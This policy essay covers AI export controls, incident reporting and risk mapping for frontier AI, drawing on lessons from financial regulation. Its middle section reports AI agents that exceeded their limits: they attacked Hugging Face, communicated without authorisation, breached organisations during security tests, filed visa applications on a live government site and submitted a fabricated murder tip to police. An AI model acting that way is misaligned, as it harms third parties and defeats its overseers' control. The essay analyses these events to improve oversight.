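Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on a single company, Anthropic. Its letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, shortly after Anthropic had released two models: Mythos 5, its most capable model, which was limited to selected organisations, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for the general public. The letter required a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

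The government had heard of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN learned the warning came from Amazon. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said it revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

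US officials had worked with Anthropic before the launch. According to the statement, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours over a period of weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards. But the finding that alarmed US officials came from another company after Fable's release.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, which is why some accounts say the shutdown lasted eighteen days and others nineteen. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Reuters saw a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to. The company would look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with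 the government on standards and future releases, and inform it of any malicious activity. In effect, the department had negotiated a reporting duty with one developer, and the public learned its terms through a news agency that had seen the letter.

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the same time. It showed the model's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, first released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It released the model more widely about two weeks later. OpenAI said it did not believe this process "should become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved early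 access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

### Speed, evidence and legal basis

The security case for the June order is that the harm would have been hard to undo. If foreign intelligence services could use Fable to find unknown flaws and write working attacks, each day of access might have produced attacks that nobody could take back, whereas the government could lift a suspension at any time. Loveless, an export lawyer who presents both sides in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The administration also claimed that cooperation had failed. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official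 told reporters that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be set out in statute and be fair, clear and based on technical facts. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

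The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter cited two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave some factual support for using the second power, but it knew of no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign person. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought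 the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). Customers had no warning either. De Mooy observes that universities, hospitals and banks discovered that a government decision could cut off a supplier they relied on. Before signing the letter, officials could have used a sector map to see who those customers were.

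Outsiders cannot tell whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify the shutdown, because the letter left out the evidence. Officials may have acted before publishing a standard because the matter was urgent, but that does not explain why they had still not published one in the autumn.

### AI systems that acted outside their limits

From July on, companies disclosed cases in which their models had broken into or misused outside systems, mostly during testing or training.

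The first of these events to become public was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably done it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen the agents communicating without permission, but nobody escalated the matter, according to an admission by OpenAI that the US congressman Greg Casar cited in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive (Casar, 2026).

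Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later, after searching more than 141,000 test runs, it announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests (PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026)). The earliest of the three cases was in April. The test instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The first search missed a batch of records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January, while assembling material for METR (SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches involving their models in 2026.

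The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, reports that OpenAI's models also broke into government sites in Australia and the United States. The Australian break-in, on 18 June, involved an online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI and the Australian authorities knew of it by 10 September, 84 days later. The American sites included those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Russian outlet The Insider, in *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, describes the American incidents more mildly than TVN24, citing OpenAI's account of unforeseen interactions with the sites. It adds that Transluce, an outside research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents that probably belonged to OpenAI.

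In October it emerged that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. In one test, a model could not load the practice copy of a government form it was supposed to complete, so it found and used the real one. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none. Another Claude model found a police website asking for information about a murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting of someone near the scene and submitted it, but a spam filter stopped the message before detectives saw it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier breaches, and that the White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

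People can also misuse a model that has not been released. In April an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had gained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. At the time, the government was still working out which organisations should be allowed to use Mythos Preview.

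### How long the news took to travel

The table shows when each party learned of these events. "Unknown" means the accounts above do not establish the date. All dates are in 2026 except where the year is in dispute.

| Event | When it happened | Developer knew | Authority knew | Public knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July; one team saw signs in late May | Unknown | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents |
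| OpenAI model and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | By 10 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents on US government sites | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI; Transluce for the Education Department attempt |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | Earliest in April | 23–30 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | Unknown | By 10 September | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR |
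| Contractors' access to Mythos Preview | Unknown; lasted several weeks | April | Unknown | About September | Outside tip |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Visa forms on State Department site | One in May, 19 in August (year disputed) | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Meta's breach | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
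| Google's breach | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Accounts of the visa applications disagree about the year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts 19 of the applications in August 2025 and the other in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them all in 2026, with the single application first. If PJ Media is right, most of the applications went unnoticed for over a year.

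The column for authorities has the most gaps. Officials may have known of some events before the public did, because the companies could have told them privately. Where the dates are complete, most of the delay came before the developer itself knew. In the case of the police tip, Anthropic took 72 days to discover what its model had done and another nine to tell the police department, 81 days in total. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that police criticised both the detection and the reporting as too slow.

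### What officials could have known earlier

Companies had some facts well before officials needed them, whether or not the law required a report in any of these cases. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, so the developer had a working model at least several days before its announcement, and probably weeks. If officials had received the model's test results then, they could have met the banks sooner and had more time to decide who would control access. But a single report might have gone out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a later version of the same preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

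OpenAI's team noticed the unauthorised communication about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report such behaviour might have brought in someone who recognised its importance. It might equally have failed, because the team would first have had to realise that the behaviour was worth reporting. Before the Three Mile Island accident, by contrast, an engineer had understood the earlier valve failure and written a memo about it.

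A reporting deadline could have brought the police tip forward by about nine days and the visa forms by perhaps two weeks, but it would not have shortened the months before Anthropic found them. The evidence was in the company's own records all that time, and the company searched them only after a competitor's model had caused a scandal. Requiring the company to search those records regularly would have helped more than a short reporting deadline.

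Sending the records to a regulator would not be enough. After the fourth breach, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. Automatic screening picked out 9.2 million that might involve the internet, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known breaches and no others as serious. CFTC staff missed the warning in LTCM's accounts even though they had only a little over a thousand returns to read.

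Reports made quickly can also be wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. About six weeks later, it withdrew that explanation for the most serious case. Further experiments indicated that Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that the systems were real, and that it kept attacking when researchers made that evidence clearer. An official who had relied on the first report would have treated the matter as a problem of faulty network settings.

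Under any reporting duty, officials would still have missed some of the danger, because the developer did not know about it. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The testers who spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards had not reported the jailbreak that led to the shutdown.

In August, Casar also asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether the company had told anyone. Anthropic may have an answer. Casar says its reply did not address the question, and a single member of Congress has no power to compel the company to answer.

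## Deciding what to map

A regulator that can demand information still has to decide what to ask for. Financial regulators faced that choice after the 2008 financial crisis, when they knew they had lacked information but had not agreed on what was missing. In April 2009 a working group of the G20, a forum of large economies, asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the FSB to draw up a list. Their staff delivered it that October as *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009).

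### The list that came out of 2008

The IMF and FSB staff found information missing in three areas. The first was the build-up of risk in the financial sector, where regulators could not see how much lightly regulated firms had borrowed, or where losses would fall once banks had passed risks to others through contracts like AIG's. Regulators also lacked data on links between large institutions in different countries, including "crowded trades", in which many firms buy the same kind of asset or borrow in the same market and may all need to get out at the same time. Finally, they knew too little about how vulnerable each country's households, companies and government were to a shock such as a fall in house prices.

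The staff made 20 recommendations: six on risk inside the financial sector, seven on international connections, five on domestic data, and two on publication and follow-up. Among other things, they wanted measures of borrowing across the whole financial system and a common form on which the largest global banks would report their exposures to different sectors and countries. They also asked for figures on the spread between firms as well as totals, because the average can look safe even when a few firms are in serious danger. Some officials had not known about useful data that already existed.

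According to the report, the crisis was "not the result of a lack of proper economic and financial statistics", but gaps in the data affected how it unfolded, because officials and investors had to react to events in areas that existing statistics covered poorly or too late. The first point fits the history of Bear Stearns, whose supervisors had the main facts and did not act on them.

Closing the gaps took nearly thirteen years. The first phase of the G20's Data Gaps Initiative ran until September 2015 and dealt largely with definitions and methods. The second was meant to get countries to collect and publish the figures regularly. The pandemic delayed its end by six months, to December 2021, and the FSB (2022) and the IMF marked its completion in June 2022.

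Even then, some countries had not finished. The closing report, IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022), records that 18 G20 economies supplied the basic statistics on cross-border banking, but only 13 supplied the version that combines each bank with its foreign branches and subsidiaries. In many cases no existing return included the necessary detail, so authorities had to change what they collected. Agencies within one country often had to negotiate agreements before they could share data.

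The effort did produce information that officials used. Japan began collecting detailed data on securities financing, a form of short-term lending against bonds, in December 2018. When markets seized up in March 2020, the Bank of Japan could study how the network of lenders and borrowers behaved. Many of the biggest global banks now regularly report the exposures they share, though only a limited group of officials can see the results. The IMF and FSB believe that the new data improved governments' response to the pandemic, but they were assessing their own project.

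A third phase, on subjects such as climate, household wealth and digital money, started in 2023. According to the IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025), the 25 participating economies had closed 38 of 300 gaps by August 2025 and did not consider another 70 an immediate priority. Participation is voluntary, and several countries complained that they had too few staff and poor access to private data.

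AI regulators could not wait thirteen years, since a model can go from training to release in months. Their task is smaller in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers, mostly in one or two countries. But the G20's experience is a reason to begin with a short list, settle definitions early, and make reporting compulsory where the information matters most.

### Asking firms what would happen to them

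The G20 list set out which areas regulators should look at, but not how to measure the danger in each. *Risk Topography*, a preliminary paper by Brunnermeier, Gorton and Krishnamurthy (2010), proposed a method that relies on asking every firm the same hypothetical questions every quarter.

*Risk Topography* starts from a weakness in balance sheets, which list what a firm owns and owes on a given day. In an interest-rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. When a bank signs a swap at the market price, the swap is worth nothing, so it adds nothing to the balance sheet. Yet if the contract covers $1 billion and rates move against the bank by one percentage point, the bank loses $10 million a year. The published version of the paper states that officials cannot detect systemic risk from balance-sheet items or from ratios such as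 leverage. Banks' own risk models do capture such contracts, but each bank models its own risk without accounting for what other banks will do.

Under the proposal, the regulator picks scenarios. House prices might fall by 20, 30 or 40 percent. Lenders might demand two, three or four times the usual safety margin on collateral. The firm might be unable to raise new cash for one, three or six months, or its largest trading partner might default. For each scenario, the firm uses its own models to estimate the value of its assets, the value of its equity (what would be left for shareholders), the cash it could raise at once from its assets, and the cash its creditors could demand at once.

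Some questions combine two shocks. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the extreme example of a firm that sells contracts that pay out only if house prices fall and safety margins double at the same time. If the regulator asked about each shock separately, the firm would truthfully report no loss from either.

### The liquidity index

The two cash figures make up a *liquidity index*. Each asset gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of its value the firm could turn into cash immediately. Cash has a weight of 1. A mortgage security has a weight of 1 minus the *haircut*, the share of its value that a lender refuses to lend against. Debts have negative weights. Overnight debt has a weight of −1, because the lender can ask for all of it back tomorrow, and longer-term debt falls between −1 and 0. Equity has a weight of 0, since shareholders cannot demand their money back. The firm's net liquidity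 is the sum of each amount multiplied by its weight.

Take a firm with 10 of cash and 90 of mortgage securities, which it has paid for with 85 of overnight debt and 15 of equity:

| | Amount | Weight, 10% haircut | Contribution | Weight, 20% haircut | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Mortgage securities | 90 | 0.9 | 81 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Overnight debt | 85 | −1 | −85 | −1 | −85 |
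| Equity | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net liquidity** | | | **6** | | **−3** |

The firm has 100 of assets, made up of 10 in cash and 90 in securities, funded by 85 of overnight debt and 15 of equity. With a haircut of 10 percent on the securities, it could repay every overnight lender and have 6 left. At 20 percent, it would be 3 short. The limit is a haircut of about 16.7 percent, where the firm's cash plus the 75 it could borrow against the securities exactly covers the debt. An official who looked only at the balance sheet would see no difference between these cases.

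The way the firm borrows matters as much as the amount. Suppose 40 of the 85 it borrowed were a multi-year loan with a weight of −0.25. At the 20 percent haircut, its net liquidity would be 10 + 72 − 45 − 10 = 27. This firm could wait for the market to recover, whereas the original one would probably have to sell securities or stop lending.

### What many similar answers mean

The regulator next needs to estimate how firms would respond and how their responses would affect everyone else. If one bank is short of cash and the others are sound, the others can buy its assets and the problem doesn't spread. If nearly all of them are short, they try to sell to one another but few can buy, so prices fall further and more banks run short of cash. If a modest initial fall in house prices is enough to start a wave of selling, prices can therefore be more likely to end up falling a lot than a little.

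For this reason, under the proposal each firm also names the scenarios in which it would lose the most. If the answers differ, the danger looks contained, because firms that do well in a given scenario can absorb the losses of those that do badly. If many firms start to name the same scenario, they would all be in trouble at once if it happened, so the regulator adds it to every firm's questions for the next quarter. The regulator can therefore find a shared risk without guessing it in advance, even if no firm knows that others share it.

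The answers can also reveal that firms' emergency plans conflict. Before the stock-market crash of October 1987, many investors planned to protect themselves by selling shares automatically as prices fell. Each plan made sense alone, but they could not all work at once, because every seller needs a buyer. Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted regulators to publish anonymised totals so that firms would notice such conflicts and change their plans early.

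If regulators publish banks' figures, rivals may trade against a bank whose positions they can infer, and bad news may start a run. Brunnermeier and Krishnamurthy's *Introduction to "Risk Topography"* (2014) explains that the economists Augustin Landier and David Thesmar treat publication as a choice about how detailed the figures are, how often they appear and how long the regulator waits before releasing them.

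The method's inventors acknowledge that it is meant to detect risk as it builds up. Officials could not use it during a crisis to find out who stands to lose if a particular firm fails, as they needed to with Lehman and AIG. For that they would need records of individual contracts.

Darrell Duffie, another economist, suggested a smaller version that regulators could start almost at once. In his "10-by-10-by-10" proposal, ten important firms each report their gains or losses in ten scenarios, and for each scenario they name the ten trading partners with which they have the most at stake. Regulators would receive 100 results for the firms and 1,000 figures for their partners. Many financial firms already collect this information to manage their own risk, so the extra work is mostly making it uniform. Brunnermeier and Krishnamurthy think the answers might have pointed to AIG before 2008 even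 if AIG had not been one of the ten, because other firms would have kept listing it. The definition of "at stake" would be important, though, since LTCM never showed up in lists that subtracted collateral.

### An inventory for frontier AI

Under the same approach, a regulator would record nine things about frontier developers. Each entry takes up developers' time, so the regulator should leave out anything that no decision depends on. The indicators and intervals in the table are examples, and officials would need to test them with developers before settling on them.

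| What to map | Measurable indicator | Update | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing stock | AI chips owned or rented, by type and site, with the share used for training, experiments and customers | Quarterly, and when a large site opens | Which companies and sites to watch |
| Training runs | Planned and completed computing operations, start date and expected end | At the start of each large run, then monthly | When to book testers and warn other agencies |
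| Capabilities before release | Scores on an agreed set of dangerous tasks, with the time and tools allowed | At set points in training and before first internal use | Whether to ask for stronger safeguards or alert likely targets |
| Internal deployment | Agents running at once, what each may do without approval, and number of breaches of those limits | Monthly, and before any major new permission | Whether to seek tighter limits or an outside inspection |
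| AI R&D automation | Human hours, agent hours and elapsed time for a standard set of research projects | Quarterly | How soon to expect the next model, and how often to update everything else |
| Security of model weights | People and accounts able to copy the weights; result of the latest test break-in | Every six months, and after any change in storage | Whether the company needs better protection before training a stronger model |
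| Safeguards | Share of a standard set of attacks that succeeds, and hours from report to repair | At each release and after major changes | Whether to widen or narrow access |
| Shared suppliers | Ten most important suppliers, and how long the developer could work without each | Every six months | Which failures to plan for across companies |
| Planned responses | Hours needed to withdraw a model, block a group of users or stop all agents, and who can order it | Yearly, and after each drill | Which emergency orders a company could carry out |

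Regulators could start with hardware because they can check it independently. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. An official could compare chip makers' sales with what developers and data centres report owning, and investigate any discrepancy. *The Closing Window* concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records. Its author, Peter Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraining AI development, and he has in mind a system strict enough to stop that development. He notes that governments willing to accept less assurance would have less need for such close monitoring.

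The same number of chips can also train a more capable model each year, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Estimates of that reduction range from 3 times a year to 60 times. After two years, a data centre could train a model that would once have needed nine times as many chips at the lower rate, or 3,600 times as many at the higher rate. A chip count can show which companies are able to compete at the frontier, but with estimates this far apart, officials would need test results to know what those companies' models can do.

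An official also can't tell from a chip count who could use a stolen model. Barnett writes that a developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model that anyone with the weights could then run on a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can prove afterwards that every copy is gone. An official therefore needs to know, before a company has trained a model, how well the company protects its weights.

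Capability tests become less useful as AI systems approach the highest scores the tests can record. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. This complicates a method that depends on asking the same questions for years. Testers could run old and new tests side by side for a while so that they can join the two series of results, as statisticians often do when they replace a price index.

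For internal deployment, what a model is allowed to do is more informative than how many staff use it. A thousand employees who draft e-mails with it pose less risk than one agent that can start a training run or reach the internet. Casar asked Anthropic for the number of breaches. If that number were a standing entry, it would reach an official with the power to insist on an answer. A low number could mean that the company had not looked, so the entry would also have to include how many of its records the company searched.

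Officials can make a similar mistake with safeguards by counting hours of testing, which measure effort. Fable 5 was tested at length, but the testers did not find the jailbreak that led to its shutdown. The share of attacks that succeed is a better measure of how well safeguards work, although a standard set of attacks will not include those invented later.

Shared suppliers can expose developers to intruders as well as outages. The people who gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview worked for data-labelling contractors. If several developers use the same contractor, one badly run office could expose all of their models, and each developer would see only its own contract.

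The Commerce Department could have used the entry on planned responses when it drafted its June order against Anthropic. If officials had known how long the company needed to separate foreign users from American ones, they could have weighed a complete shutdown before they signed. They could also have compared companies' plans to find conflicts like those of 1987. For example, several developers might plan to rent spare computing from the same cloud provider in an emergency.

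### Two measures of AI R&D automation

Developers already publish some figures on AI R&D automation, and they agree that outsiders need them. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies like itself. OpenAI considers it necessary to disclose risks, incidents and safeguards, but says the public also needs to understand how AI systems are driving research inside the laboratories.

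In 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models were writing 80 percent of its code. OpenAI instead reported that, "as of mid-August", its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

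Anthropic's 80 percent and OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-days per human day measure different things. The ratio puts the agents' share at 3.1 out of 4.1 days, or about 76 percent, but its closeness to Anthropic's figure means nothing. Anthropic counted code and left out everything else that researchers do, while OpenAI counted effort, whatever it produced. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment therefore raises OpenAI's figure but not Anthropic's. OpenAI's ratio would also rise if people left and the agents did no more than before. If agents work 310 days, for example, the ratio is 3.1 when people work 100 days and 5 when they work 62.

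Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns that 3.1 workdays may sound like the equivalent of extra researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process. If a task takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose writing code takes up 40 percent of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the project could not go more than about 1.7 times as fast until something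 else improved.

The two companies also measured themselves, using definitions they chose. The productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos Preview is a third kind of measure, based on their beliefs about their own work.

A regulator could avoid much of this problem by asking for the numbers behind the ratios. If each developer reported its human hours, agent hours, amount of code by author and how much of that code a person had reviewed, officials could calculate both companies' measures for each company. They would still need a direct test of speed, such as how long a standard research project takes with and without the company's best model. The developers would have to agree on the projects, and they might object that it is expensive to take staff away from their work to do research without the model.

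The answer affects the rest of the inventory. Quarterly reports are frequent enough if a new generation of models takes a year to develop, but too infrequent if it takes two months. Barnett adds that governments could restrain AI research partly by tracking researchers, because so few people can advance the frontier, but that this would work far less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

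### How far the comparison with finance holds

Banks can add up their exposures because they measure them all in money. Regulators can check some of the totals. In a derivatives contract, one party's gain is the other's loss, so the sum across all firms should be zero. If it isn't, a firm has misreported or is missing from the list.

AI risk has no common unit, so nobody can add a score on a hacking test to the number of agents with internet access, or say how much of one offsets a given amount of the other. Often it makes no sense to add up even a single indicator across companies, since ten models that each fail at a task are not equivalent to one that succeeds.

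Regulators can count chips and match them with sales, and the computing a developer rents should appear in both its own records and its cloud provider's. Time is the closest thing to a shared unit for what can't be counted this way. They could compare how long different companies take to discover a breach and to stop it, and whether they get faster from year to year, although this would not show how much harm an hour of delay does.

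Economists have started measuring before they had everything they needed. During the Great Depression, no comprehensive measure of national income existed, so Presidents Hoover and Roosevelt made policy with the help of share prices, the number of loaded railway wagons and incomplete figures for factory output. Simon Kuznets, Richard Stone and others then built the national accounts on what Brunnermeier and Krishnamurthy call incomplete theories of the economy. The liquidity index also rests on judgement, since somebody has to decide what weight to give a ten-year loan. These examples are a fair argument for starting early, but Kuznets could use prices to add steel and bread together, and an AI regulator has no comparable common unit.

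In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) object to the idea that regulators can map danger in advance. They call it "almost axiomatic that crises happen where the authorities are not looking", because regulators who had been looking would have acted and prevented the crisis. The financial system is so complex that supervisors can monitor only a small part of it, and if they tried to watch everything, most of their alarms would be false. They usually learn which data mattered only after a crisis. Records of past crises hardly help, because a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last. The paper is about banks that use AI, but the argument applies at least as well to AI developers, whose products are newer and less well understood.

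They add that once officials rely on a number, firms find ways to improve it without reducing the risk, which economists call Goodhart's law. A developer whose safeguards score badly might train its next model to resist only the standard attacks. Firms also cannot truthfully say how they would act in a future emergency, because they do not know. The circumstances will be different, and the people in charge may be too.

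Repeated scenario questions partly meet these objections. Brunnermeier and Krishnamurthy separate the trigger of a crisis, which changes each time, from underlying vulnerabilities that recur, such as heavy borrowing and dependence on short-term loans. Danielsson and Uthemann accept a very similar list of recurring causes. A regulator that asks every firm for its worst cases need not know where to look, because an unplanned concentration will appear as the same answer from several firms. If four developers separately name the loss of the same cloud provider, or a flaw in the same security software, officials have found a weak point that none of the four could have known the others shared.

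The method also depends less on firms' promises than it may seem to, because Brunnermeier and colleagues mainly ask what a shock would do to a firm's value and cash. As the answers accumulated, they would estimate the firm's reaction from its behaviour in earlier quarters. This would help only so much, because most of those quarters would be calm, and behaviour in calm times is a poor guide to behaviour in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves recommend something similar for finance, in which authorities build AI systems that put scenarios to private firms' AI systems, combine the responses and send them back for another round. They expect firms to game that as well.

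The reply to Danielsson is weaker for AI developers because a developer may not know what its own model would do in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a bank can usually calculate what a fall in house prices would cost it. A developer can name only the bad scenarios its staff have thought of. Nobody at OpenAI escalated the early signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack, so asking the company for its worst scenario might well not have revealed them. Officials would do better to ask the developer's security staff, safety researchers and outside testers separately, and to look closely wherever their answers differ.

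## Deciding who must report

A regulator can compile an inventory of the sector only if someone has a duty to report to it. Legislators can place that duty on whoever trains a model above a certain size, companies above a certain size, anyone who carries out a listed activity, or the cloud and chip firms that supply developers. Each option leaves some firms outside the rules, and if operating outside them is cheaper, business tends to move there.

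### Shadow banking before 2008

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. This makes lending more expensive. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks set up separate companies that bought mortgage securities with money borrowed for only weeks or months. These companies did the work of a bank, but they took no deposits and had no banking licence. Many banks promised to lend to them, or to buy their debt, if other investors stopped doing so. Citigroup promised to buy back about $25 billion of this debt. The rules required much less capital for such a promise than for owning the securities.

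In 2007 investors stopped renewing the debt, and Citigroup, which had carried the risk all along, had to take the $25 billion onto its own books. Arrangements like this were part of the $60 trillion shadow banking sector that Paech describes. A supervisor who checked only whether each licensed bank met its capital requirement would have found little wrong. The warning sign was that an activity guaranteed by firms inside the regulatory perimeter was growing fast just outside it.

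AI developers could have similar reasons to keep a training run just under a limit, move it to an affiliate, or rent computing power in a country without such rules.

### Computing power as the line

A *compute threshold* covers any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. For most language models, a good estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

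Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. The computer does about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6. A model with 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) parameters and 5 × 10^13 (50 trillion) training tokens therefore takes:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

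That is above the EU's line of 10^25 and below the line of 10^26 that three American states use.

The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that rules based on a model's capabilities would be more direct, but says people often discover those capabilities only after training or even after release. He expected only a few companies to make runs this large, once or twice a year each, so the rules would not burden anyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

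A fixed line goes out of date as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. At sixfold a year, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's line. The computing needed would fall from the American line to the EU's line in about 25 months at the lower rate and 15 months at the higher.

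These rates are very uncertain. At 60 times a year, the highest estimate Barnett reports, the same ability would take 2.8 × 10^22 operations after two years. Training thresholds also miss gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a talk in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared such reasoning to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, though he was talking about his own field. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

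A fixed computing threshold can also cover too many companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million.

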